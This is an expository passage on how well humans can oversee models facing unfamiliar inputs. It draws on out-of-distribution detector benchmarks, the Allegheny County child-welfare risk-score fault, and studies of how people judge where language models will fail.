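Recent results depend heavily on the choice of outliers. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 15 sets of outliers, using an accurate image classifier with 1,000 classes. With each detector set to accept 95 per cent of ordinary images, the lowest miss rate was 1.2 per cent on a set of plant pictures and 16.9 per cent on a carefully checked set from 2023.

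On their own new set of 655 pictures, the best detector missed 65 per cent. Somebody had once labelled each picture with one of the 1,000 classes, but none of the pictures belongs to any of those classes. For example, a picture of a fish called a Denison barb had the label "electric ray". Every combination of classifier and detector missed at least 51 per cent. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* reports a similar but smaller contrast for a single detector, whose AUROC was about 95 per cent on an easy set and 73 per cent on a hard one.

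Detectors do much better if someone can name the outliers in advance. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested a model that can compare pictures with written labels. It missed 6 per cent of the outliers when given the correct names of everything in the new set, and 51 per cent when a language model suggested the names. An overseer rarely has a list of correct names, because unexpected inputs are by definition hard to name beforehand.

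Detection improves only slowly as networks get larger. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the representations of both inliers and outliers, an advantage that no real detector has. Even with the largest network they tested, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on a difficult set, because it could not separate some outliers' representations from those of ordinary images.

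Most of these tests use pictures of new classes, which the model cannot label correctly, rather than covariate shifts such as a hospital's change of camera. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* that research has concentrated on new classes and that there is little or no consensus about covariate shift. The published figures are therefore only a rough guide to how well a detector would help someone overseeing a model under covariate shift.

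### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are outliers, and a detector flags 90 per cent of the outliers and 5 per cent of the ordinary inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 90 of the 100 outliers and 495 of the 9,900 ordinary inputs. Only 90 of the 585 alerts, or about 15 per cent, are correct.

Catching all 100 outliers would raise the share of correct alerts to only 17 per cent. The false alarm rate matters much more because ordinary inputs are so common. To make half the alerts correct while still catching 90 outliers, the developer would have to cut false alarms from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent of ordinary inputs. Raising the cutoff reduces false alarms but also makes the detector miss more outliers.

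The share of alerts that are correct also changes when the inputs shift. If outliers rise from 1 to 20 per cent of inputs, the same detector produces 1,800 correct alerts and 400 false ones, so 82 per cent are correct. An overseer who learned when outliers were rare that alerts are usually false would then be mistaken.

Park and colleagues' confidence score has the same problem, because it is designed to give 5 per cent of ordinary inputs a score below 90. In their user study, half the inputs were outliers and every low score was justified. If only 1 per cent of users' photographs were outliers, most low scores would belong to ordinary photographs, and users might stop taking the scores seriously.

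At the original rates, an estate agent who prices twenty flats a week would get about one false alarm a week and one correct alert every five or six weeks. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the agent spends 65 minutes for every outlier found. That is worthwhile if a typical outlier would cost the agency 200,000 euros, but the agent may not think so after a month of false alarms.

The arithmetic is certain, but the evidence about its effect on attention is mostly indirect. *Dataset Shift in Clinical AI*, a newsletter for physicians, warns that frequent false alarms erode clinicians' confidence. Its example is the sepsis alert described earlier, which a committee at the University of Michigan Hospital switched off and clinicians later retrained on newer data and brought back. Because the committee made that decision, and the alert was for a disease, the example does not show how individual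 doctors respond to alerts about outliers. In the hotel-review experiment, practice on a model's mistakes made people less willing to accept its good advice. Overseers who see mostly false alerts might similarly start to ignore the correct ones.

An overseer may also rely too much on the absence of an alert. In the example, 9,415 inputs get no alert and only 10 of them are outliers, so an overseer who stops checking these inputs will be right 99.9 per cent of the time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which such trust developed quickly. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists,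 and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The radiologists were responding to suggested diagnoses, and people may respond differently to a missing alert.

### Showing people the training data

An overseer can't tell from a score what is unusual about an input, but might be able to by comparing it with examples from the training data. Olson and colleagues tested this with 60 people recruited through university mailing lists. The training set had 5,000 photographs of faces, and the new set had 10,000, of which 1,000 contained a shift. In one task, the new photographs included glasses, smiles and neckties that were absent from the training set. In the other, they included hats and facial hair. Participants had ten to twenty minutes for each task and could name up to five differences.

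The researchers compared two ways of choosing which photographs to show. In the first, the participant picked a photograph that a detector had scored as unusual, and saw similar training photographs beside similar new ones. In the second, the participant picked one of ten groups of new photographs and saw that group beside the nearest training photographs.

They also compared two measures of similarity. One used the internal representation of a standard image classifier. The other used that of a network trained to estimate the density ratio between training and use, p(x)/q(x), so it emphasised whatever distinguished the old photographs from the new ones. The table shows how many of the 15 people in each condition found each difference.

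| Difference | Single photograph, standard | Group, standard | Single photograph, density ratio | Group, density ratio | All 60 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 4 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 26 |
| Smiles | 6 | 7 | 13 | 7 | 33 |
| Neckties | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Hats | 14 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 58 |
| Facial hair | 6 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 15 |

People found 47 per cent of the differences overall. They found 60 per cent in the best condition, which combined a single photograph with the density ratio, and 36 per cent in the worst. Nearly everyone noticed the hats, but very few noticed the neckties. Participants also reported differences that did not exist, averaging between 0.5 and 1.8 per person depending on the condition. They made fewer of these errors when they started from a single photograph, probably because they had something definite to compare with the rest.

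These rates are rather low, given that the differences were familiar and visible and participants knew to look for them. Olson and colleagues did not include a test without any shift, so it is unclear how often people would report one when nothing had changed. The better measure of similarity also requires a large batch of new photographs, so it cannot help with the first outlier to arrive. The method is more useful to someone reviewing a month of inputs than to someone deciding about one patient.

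Chai, Cao and colleagues (2020, *Human-in-the-loop Outlier Detection*) used examples to help people judge individual items. Several detectors first proposed possible outliers. A program then grouped the remaining items and picked one typical member of each large group. People saw a possible outlier beside a few of these typical items and marked any that belonged to the same category as it. If they marked none, the item counted as an outlier. People only had to compare categories, so they didn't need to know what a statistical outlier is.

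The researchers gave each question to three of ten students and used the majority answer. One dataset contained 1,070 products listed as mobile phones, of which 74 were really accessories such as cases and chargers. In one set-up, 98 per cent of the items identified as outliers from the students' answers were accessories, compared with 43 to 56 per cent for the detectors alone. In another, the students found 98 per cent of the accessories, compared with 80 to 90 per cent for the detectors.

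Chai and colleagues also compared showing people typical items with having them label each item directly as an outlier or not. With the same number of questions about a collection of research papers, people found 96 per cent of the outliers when shown typical items and 85 per cent by direct labelling. The researchers attribute the improvement to the typical items, but the methods also differed in which items people were asked about, so the typical items may explain only part of it.

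The method did less well on 214 samples of glass, each described by nine measurements. A score combining the share of outliers people found with the share of their choices that were correct was 83 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for the research papers. The figure is imprecise because only nine of the glass samples were outliers, but people may well find rows of measurements, which many overseers work with, harder to compare than titles and authors.

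### Who decides which differences matter

The students were good at recognising a phone case among phones, but an overseer has a slightly different task, which is to notice when the training data contains few similar inputs. Chai and colleagues wanted to remove products that did not belong in the list, so they counted it as a mistake when a detector flagged a real phone with few similar phones in the data. That kind of flag could be valuable to someone who oversees a price model. An overseer who compares a flat of 200 square metres with typical flats might conclude that it belongs with them because it is obviously a flat, even though the training data contains hardly any flats of that size.

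Researchers who build detectors also disagree about which differences a detector should flag. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) uses a "full-spectrum" test in which pictures of familiar classes under changed conditions count as in-distribution, so a detector is penalized for flagging them. Viviers and colleagues want to flag degraded images regardless of what a model does with them, partly because they can reveal a fault in the equipment. Flagging the same blurred photograph could therefore count as a false alarm in one test and a success in the other. A published false alarm rate depends on such choices, and a hospital that buys a detector may not know which ones the developer made.

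Li and colleagues argue that for mild covariate shifts, it is often better to build a model that copes with the change than one that flags it. The two aims can conflict. When they trained a network to be unsure about a set of outliers, a common way to improve detection, it got better at detecting most kinds of new class, but its accuracy on familiar classes under changed conditions fell by more than 10 per cent. Developers also design networks to ignore harmless changes, such as where an object appears in a picture, so the networks' outputs are a poor way to detect those changes.

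Another approach is to flag only the inputs that a particular model gets wrong. Viviers and colleagues object that each model would then have its own criteria for rejecting data. For an overseer, this is more of an advantage than a drawback, because the overseer has to correct one particular model. But someone needs the true answers to find out which inputs that model gets wrong.

Suppose a clinic replaces its camera and a detector starts to flag every skin photograph. The clinic could have specialists check the model's answers on the first 100. If the error rate has risen from 8 to 26 per cent, as it roughly did for Park and colleagues' skin model on images from another source, the specialists should find about 26 errors. If the rate is still 8 per cent, they would rarely find more than 14. A rise from 8 to 10 per cent would take many hundreds of photographs to detect. The clinic also has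 to decide beforehand how large a rise it would accept.

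## Child welfare screeners who overrode wrong risk scores

Overseers can sometimes catch a bad output without recognising anything unusual about the input, because their own information about a case may lead them to disagree with the model. The best field evidence comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where a software fault made a child welfare tool display wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong.

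### The tool and the fault

When someone calls Allegheny County's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether the county should investigate the family. State law requires an investigation in some cases, such as those involving bodily injury, and leaves the others to their discretion. Besides the caller's account, they can look up hundreds of items in county records, including earlier calls about the family and the adults' criminal history. Few people could use all this systematically for every call, so in August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses the records into one risk score.

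The original tool used two models, trained on calls from April 2010 to July 2014. One estimated the chance that the county would later remove a child from home, and the other estimated the chance of another call about the child. The tool converted each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and displayed only the highest score for any child in the case. If a child's score for removal was 18 or more, the tool also displayed a flag, and a supervisor had to approve any decision not to investigate.

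Many of the models' features were counts or yes-or-no indicators that a program calculated from county databases during the call. Some of the database queries wrongly returned zero. The model might therefore receive a count of zero for a family with three earlier calls, and the screener might see a score of 8 instead of 15, which would not look wrong on its own. An out-of-distribution detector might have missed the fault too, because zero is probably a common value for many of these counts.

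*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) compared the displayed scores with scores recalculated later from corrected data. The paper extends the 2020 study and covers 10,946 cases from August 2016 to December 2017 in which staff saw a score and were free to decide.

| Displayed score | Cases | Flag wrongly missing | Flag wrongly shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 5,836 | 1,682 | 1 |
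| Correct | 2,458 | 223 | 7 |
| Too high | 2,652 | 53 | 33 |
| All | 10,946 | 1,958 | 41 |

Only 22 per cent of the displayed scores were exactly right, but most of the errors were small. The flags had more serious errors and were missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 cases that should have had one. A flag could be wrong even when the displayed score was right, because the flag depended only on the model that predicted removal. For example, if a child scored 19 for the risk of another call, the screen showed 19 whether the removal score was 18 or 15, but the flag appeared only if the removal score was 18.

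### What staff did with the wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared cases that had similar displayed scores but different corrected ones. If staff had relied only on the display, they would have investigated these cases at the same rate. But among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and only about 30 per cent of the others. (The 2020 study selected its cases slightly differently, so its percentages do not match the table exactly.)

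Among cases that should have had a flag, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score for removal was more than 12 points too low.

The investigations suggest that many of these decisions were right. When staff investigated a family whose displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, the county then provided services more than half the time, compared with 15 per cent for other families in that range. The caseworkers who investigate do not see the score, so it could not have influenced them directly.

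The evidence is much weaker for scores that were too high. The only clear sign that staff investigated these cases less often was at the top of the scale. They investigated 66 per cent of all flagged cases and 57 per cent of wrongly flagged ones, which De-Arteaga and colleagues interpreted as people correcting the tool. But if the 2020 study had about as many wrong flags as the later version, which had 41, the nine-point difference could easily be chance.

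The 2022 analysis found weak evidence of the opposite. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for cases with an inflated score and a wrong flag as for similar cases with a correct score and no flag. These investigations also led to services less often. The difference in investigations was not significant by the strict standard that Fogliato and colleagues had chosen, but it is consistent with the flag's design, which made declining to investigate more trouble than investigating.

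Professionals do not always resist such errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human mistakes. The judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences and to discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

### Ignoring a score and correcting it

A screener who never looked at the score would also have investigated the right families more often than the displayed score suggested. The pattern alone therefore does not show that anyone used the score or noticed that it was wrong.

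The tool still influenced decisions. Among cases whose corrected score called for a flag, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent after the tool was introduced, while the share of all cases investigated stayed at about 45 per cent. Staff must have given some weight to both the tool and their own information.

Screeners could produce the observed pattern without suspecting a fault, even if they always gave the tool's score the same weight. Suppose a screener who has heard the call and read the records would rate a family 16 on the tool's scale, and investigates anything above 12. The tool wrongly displays 8. If the screener gives the tool's score a weight of 0.25, the combined judgement is 14 and the county investigates, which is the right decision. With a weight of 0.6, about the average in the third apartment experiment, the combined judgement would be 11.2 and the county would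 not investigate.

The range of 11 to 15 may also overstate how well people resist a wrong score, because staff seem to pay little attention to mid-range scores. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman et al., 2022) found that the county's staff generally disregarded them. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick et al., 2026) likewise found, in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, that people paid attention mainly to very high and very low scores.

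### Information that the model lacked

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners were able to override wrong scores because they had the call and the original records. When a query wrongly returned zero to the model, screeners could still find the family's history in the system. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed.

Kawakami and colleagues watched staff at work and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. Their observations support this explanation, although they date from years after the fault. In one case, staff believed that a high score came mainly from the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, so they overrode it. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative. The tool had no data on the visit, and staff chose to investigate. They also discounted scores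 that seemed to reflect a custody dispute in which the parents kept reporting each other.

These decisions skip most of the four steps. A screener who knows that the father is in jail does not need to know which families the model learned from, or whether this one is unusual among them. The last step is also easier, because a screener only has to judge whether the case calls for an investigation, while an estate agent who distrusts a price has to work out a better one. The participants in the reoffending experiments also made yes-or-no decisions, but they saw only the features that the model used, so they had no other information to check its prediction against.

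Forming a view before seeing the score probably helps. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that screeners gathered information and made a recommendation before they ran the tool. The supervisor then saw both the recommendation and the score. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a similar order in another county, where a team heard the whole allegation read aloud before anyone consulted the score.

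Kawakami and colleagues describe screeners using the score to make their recommendations. One said the score had never changed their mind, but then switched to recommending an investigation while being observed because the score was high. Some staff felt pressure to agree with the tool because an analytics team held monthly meetings about how often they overrode its flags. They said they sometimes followed it against their own judgement.

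### What staff believed about the tool

Staff overrode the tool despite knowing little about how it worked. The county deliberately told them little about the model so that they could not manipulate its inputs to get the score they wanted. Some tried to work it out themselves by guessing the score before running the tool, as a game, or by running it with and without a particular relative to see what changed.

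The screeners were often right about what affected the score. They thought that more previous calls and younger children raised it, and both did. They also thought that larger families scored higher, which was only partly true, because having more children lowered the score. Some thought that the allegations made no difference, although the tool had included broad types of allegation since 2018. One screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score, then saw a score rise after entering new allegations of neglect and drug use.

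These beliefs can help staff explain a high score, but they are about the effect of each feature, not how many similar families were in the training data. They are also a poor basis for diagnosing a fault. One supervisor saw a score change from 14 to 7 though the inputs seemed unchanged, which could have been a malfunction or the effect of a feature the supervisor didn't know about. Experiences like this led some staff to distrust the tool in general.

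De-Arteaga and colleagues note that if the tool had displayed its feature values, screeners might have discovered the fault, since a zero beside "earlier calls" would contradict the family's file, or they might have trusted the values and stopped checking the file. Overriding wrong scores one at a time does not repair the query that causes them. Staff could send comments to the people who maintained the tool, but several told Kawakami and colleagues that the replies were unhelpful or dismissive, and some had given up.

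### How far the result extends

The fault changed the relation between the recorded inputs and the outcome, so it was not covariate shift. Suppose that 5 per cent of children with no earlier calls are later removed from home, and 20 per cent of those with three. If a faulty query records 200 children with three earlier calls as having none, and another 800 really have none, the county will remove 80 of the 1,000 children recorded as having none, which is 8 per cent instead of 5.

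This difference matters because screeners could read a file that contradicted the faulty inputs. Under covariate shift, the inputs would be correct and the file would agree with them. If the county began to receive calls about a community almost absent from the training data, screeners could check the score only against the call and their own experience, which might also include few such families.

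The recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard. If staff had fully corrected for the display errors, they would have investigated cases with the same recalculated score at the same rate, whatever score they saw. Instead, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the errors were not random and that these families were at greater risk than even the recalculated score indicated. Alternatively, some recalculated scores may have included information that emerged later, since details such as who was identified as the perpetrator could change as a case developed. If investigations produced some of that information, they would have raised the recalculated scores of the families staff had chosen to investigate, making the screeners look better than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues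 think that such changes affected the scores less than the faulty queries did.

The county mainly learns whether a family needed services by investigating it, so the study cannot show how many children were wrongly left without an investigation by staff.

The study does not show that staff predict better than a tool that works properly. Cheng and colleagues found that the tool predicted the outcomes it was trained on better than staff did. But staff cared most about a child's immediate safety, while the tool predicted outcomes two years ahead. Following the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose families the county investigated, compared with 9 points when staff made the decisions.

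The ability to catch wrong scores may also fade. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start work after a tool is introduced will be as good at judging cases without it. When Kawakami and colleagues did their interviews, four of the nine screeners had never done the job without the tool.

### The tool since then

The county fixed the faulty queries and, in late 2018, replaced the first version of the tool with one that dropped public assistance records and added birth records. *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* (Ho and Burke, 2022), an Associated Press investigation, questioned the tool's reliability and its effect on racial disparities. The county disputed several of its points in a response listed on the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page. A fuller text of the investigation, published by the Pulitzer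 Center, reports that families are not allowed to know their scores. The people most likely to notice errors in their records therefore cannot check the scores.

According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool is still in use and now estimates the chance that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years of the call. Staff still decide whether to investigate.

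## Judging where a language model will fail

Someone who asks a language model about a lease or a rash often has nothing to check the answer against, unlike the screeners in Allegheny County, who could compare a risk score with a family's file. They also have no list of features to inspect. A language model is a program trained to predict text, and its input can be anything a person can type. Users mostly judge its limits from the answers they have already seen, which can be a poor guide to how it will answer the next question.

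### Text has no normal range

Users of a language model have no simple figure that describes its training data, whereas an estate agent could in principle learn that a pricing model was trained on flats of 30 to 90 square metres. The developers of most leading models do not disclose the training texts, and publishing them would help only a little. Reading ten trillion words at 250 words a minute would take about 76,000 years. Users could search published texts for a topic, but they would first have to suspect that it was missing.

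Defining an outlier as a very improbable input is also hard to apply to text, because every long text is improbable. If each word in an ordinary 100-word email has a probability of about 1 in 20, given the words before it, the whole email has a probability of about 1 in 10¹³⁰. A program can compare the email's probability with those of other texts of the same length, but it may then flag an email for rare surnames that don't affect the answer.

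With a language model, the first of the four steps, knowing the training distribution, is nearly impossible, and the second, noticing a departure from it, has no clear standard. People tend to skip both and ask directly whether the model is likely to be right.

### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make this judgement. They start from the fact that people choose which questions to give a model. If h(x|f) is the share of questions of type x that people put to model f, and t is 1 when the model's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the model's accuracy in use is

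Σ h(x|f) t(x, f(x)).

An ordinary test uses a fixed set of questions, but the inputs people give a deployed model depend on what they believe about it. Their beliefs can therefore cause a shift in the inputs.

Because of this, a more capable model can perform worse in use. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Users correctly conclude that the first model is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly conclude that the second can do all mathematics. If they ask the second model equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets two-thirds right, while the first gets everything right because they ask it only arithmetic questions.

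To measure people's beliefs, the researchers ran an online survey with questions from 79 tasks, including school and professional exams and puzzles designed to be hard for language models. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey did not name any model and collected 18,972 of these before-and-after judgements.

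For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore used BERT, an older and fairly small language model, to find pairs that were likely to change people's estimates, and showed those more often. After training on the survey answers, BERT predicted these pairs quite well, with an AUROC of 0.81. A simpler program that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60.

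BERT predicted that people would be more likely to change their estimate of a model after a wrong answer (46 per cent on average) than after a right one (32 per cent). A right answer to an easy question about colours did little to change what people expected on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer made a change more likely. People sensibly judge each other this way, since someone who fails an easy question will probably fail a hard one.

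Language models do not reliably follow this pattern. After seeing Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly answer a question about household saving, people became more confident that it could evaluate a short arithmetic expression, but it got the expression wrong. It also correctly tracked three football players as they swapped positions, then failed on a problem with almost the same wording. In a third pair of questions, it correctly identified what Hume thought morality was based on but failed to identify which of two people had done something clearly wrong.

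### Are more capable models harder to judge?

Vafa and colleagues then compared people's expectations with the actual answers of eight models. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is a person's belief that the answer will be right, the score for one question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

The researchers averaged these scores and divided by the highest possible average. The number α is the weight of a wrong answer relative to a right one. It is 99 for someone who would use a model only when at least 99 per cent sure of a right answer. The table shows the scores of four of the models.

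| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best when right and wrong answers counted equally and worst at the 99 per cent threshold. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

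The evidence for this reversal is rather weak. At the 99 per cent threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and is close to the average of 1 − b on those questions, where b is people's belief that the model will answer correctly. The scores therefore imply that this belief averaged a little above 60 per cent on those questions for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. The difference of 0.013 between the two models comes from a sample of 500 pairs of questions and may be chance. The evidence is also weak because the beliefs were BERT's estimates of what people would think after seeing a single answer.

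The score also ignores how many mistakes each model makes, because it is divided by the highest possible average. Suppose one model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong and people trust it on 61 per cent of those, while another gets 100 wrong and people trust it on 63 per cent. The second model would have a slightly worse score at the highest threshold, but people would trust 63 wrong answers instead of 244. The results do support the claim that people were about as likely to trust GPT-4's mistakes as those of much weaker models.

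Teaching people where a model fails can move their expectations in the wrong direction. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), users learned descriptions of the questions a model tended to get right or wrong. Before the lesson, they predicted failure on 16 questions about moral scenarios, and afterwards on only 3. The paper suggests that they had classed these questions as "sociology", which they had learned the model did well on. Users of a pricing model can easily tell that an input is a floor area, but a question in words can fit several descriptions, and the user has to pick the one that matters.

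### Fluent answers

People also judge a model by how its answer reads. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in an answer with the probability the model gave it, which is available inside the program but which users do not normally see. In an illustration from the paper, a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.46, while a person who reads the explanation is 95 per cent sure that the answer is right.

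The researchers compared people's confidence in the model's answers with the model's own probabilities and measured two gaps. The calibration gap is how much less closely people's confidence matches the model's accuracy. The discrimination gap is how much worse people are at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The 301 participants read explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. With the models' usual explanations, participants tended to overestimate that chance. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal probability, so that an explanation for a low-probability answer began with an expression of doubt, people overestimated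 less and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The choice of questions may explain some of the overestimation. The researchers picked questions on which the models' internal probabilities ranged from low to high, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent of them right. A participant who knew roughly how well a model does on ordinary questions would have overestimated its accuracy on these. The choice of questions can't explain the effect of length, though, and users see length every time.

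Matching a model's wording to its internal probability helps only if that probability predicts accuracy well, which it may not do on unfamiliar inputs. Asking a model how well it will do is even less promising. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them, and every model overestimated its success rate. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first, so the result may not hold for models that reason at length.

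Experts can judge better where a model will fail by looking at the question itself. *SciPredict* (2026) asked language models to predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. The models were more accurate on questions that human experts rated easier and more feasible to predict, while the models' own ratings predicted their accuracy poorly. So questions that are hard for people can also be hard for models, at least within one field and for people who know it well. The participants in Vafa and colleagues' survey had a harder task, because they had to generalise from one subject to another.

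### The experiment with consultants

Experts do not always use this ability once they have an answer in front of them. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to management consultants in a study of 758 participants from Boston Consulting Group. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reported the study as a working paper in 2023 and appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026 (Harvard, 2026). The title refers to the uneven boundary between what a model can and cannot do, where two tasks that seem equally hard to a person may fall on opposite sides.

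Some of the consultants worked on 18 tasks within GPT-4's ability, such as proposing ideas for a new shoe. Those who had access to it completed about 12 per cent more tasks, worked about 25 per cent faster and produced work that graders rated about 40 per cent higher.

For the others, the researchers chose a task that GPT-4 would probably get wrong. These consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet alone pointed to the wrong brand, but the interviews contained the details needed to correct it. Without the model, 84.5 per cent of consultants gave the right answer, compared with 70 per cent of those who had it and 60 per cent of those who had also received a short training in how to use it.

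Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, most consultants who went wrong with GPT-4 could probably have solved the problem alone. They had all the necessary documents, but many seem to have accepted a plausible recommendation without working through the interviews themselves. The child welfare screeners often gathered their own information before they saw a score, which may be one reason they did better. The training may have made people more willing to rely on the model, but with about 125 people in each group, the ten-point difference between the two groups with GPT-4 could also be due to chance.

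The experiment shows what can happen when a task is beyond a model's ability, but it doesn't measure how often such tasks come up, because the researchers deliberately chose one. The model they tested also dates from 2023. A current model might well solve the same task, and its users would then have to learn its limits again.

### Too hard or too unfamiliar

A task can be beyond a model's ability even when the input resembles its training data. This was probably true in the consultants' case. Business cases, interviews and spreadsheets are common kinds of text, and GPT-4 had presumably learned from many of them, but it failed to combine the two sources correctly. Llama-2's arithmetic mistake is similar, since arithmetic is common in written text.

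A model can also answer an unfamiliar question correctly. Someone might invent a card game and ask a model who won a hand. No training text describes the game, but a model that can follow written rules may still answer correctly. An overseer who looked only for unfamiliar inputs would distrust this answer and accept the consultants' wrong one.

Testing a model on addition in both base ten and base nine can help show whether it fails because the input is unfamiliar or because the task is too hard. In base ten, 27 + 35 is 62. In base nine, where each column carries at nine, it is 63. The steps are the same, but base nine is much rarer in writing. If a model does well in base ten and badly in base nine, unfamiliarity is the likely cause. If it does badly in both, the arithmetic is probably too hard for it.

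A wrong answer looks the same whether the model lacks information or the task is beyond its ability, but the remedies differ. A model that lacks information about a company's software may do well once the user pastes in the manual. If the task is beyond the model's ability, the manual won't help much, and the user has to divide the task into easier parts or do it without the model.

### Uneven performance in 2026

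Current models are far more capable, but their performance is still uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents, language models that carry out tasks on a computer, complete the company's research work without human help. From August to mid-October, they succeeded on an estimated 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

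Few outsiders could have guessed that the gap would be so large, or perhaps even which task was harder. The cause is unclear. Code for serving models may be difficult to write, or OpenAI's own systems may differ from most of the code in the training data.

The researchers may have judged the agents correctly even if the success rate is low, because delegating a task that will probably fail can still save time. If a task would take a person three hours, a 25 per cent chance of success saves 45 minutes on average. Delegating is therefore worthwhile if checking the agent's attempt takes 20 minutes and reliably reveals a failure. If the check often misses failures, the same success rate could be disastrous.

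The agents' overall success rate also depends on what people choose to give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, but OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated. Suppose an agent succeeds on 79 per cent of easier tasks and 25 per cent of harder ones. If the easier tasks grew from a fifth of its work to half, its overall success rate would rise from 36 to 52 per cent without any improvement in the agent. Vafa and colleagues described the same dependence on users' choices, though here a shift towards easier tasks would mean that people had learned what to delegate.

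Users' knowledge of a model's limits also goes out of date. Someone who learned in March what an agent could not do may be wrong by October and so rely on it too little. METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are also becoming harder for evaluators to measure. A user's impressions from a few weeks of work are much rougher than an evaluator's measurements. Scores also leave out qualities that matter in practice. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement.

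### Are rarer failures harder to notice?

For most everyday questions, the difficulty of recognizing out-of-distribution inputs probably matters less each year. Fewer inputs will be unfamiliar to a model trained on more kinds of text, and a more capable model will fail on fewer tasks. A user who asks for a summary of a well-known novel, for example, has little reason to worry about the training data.

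Users may find it hard to recognise the inputs that remain unfamiliar to the model. These often concern matters that few people have written about, such as a small firm's accounting codes or a village's grazing rules. Such matters are ordinary to the people who ask about them, so the questions don't seem unusual to them.

Rare failures also give people less to learn from. A user who has seen 50 right answers in a row may feel sure of the model, but a model that is wrong 6 per cent of the time would produce such a run about once in 22 attempts. If the mistakes are concentrated in a topic the user has not yet asked about, the user cannot learn about them from the 50 answers.

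People may also pay less attention when a model rarely makes mistakes. In visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If the same is true of reading a model's answers, people become more likely to miss each remaining mistake as mistakes become rarer.

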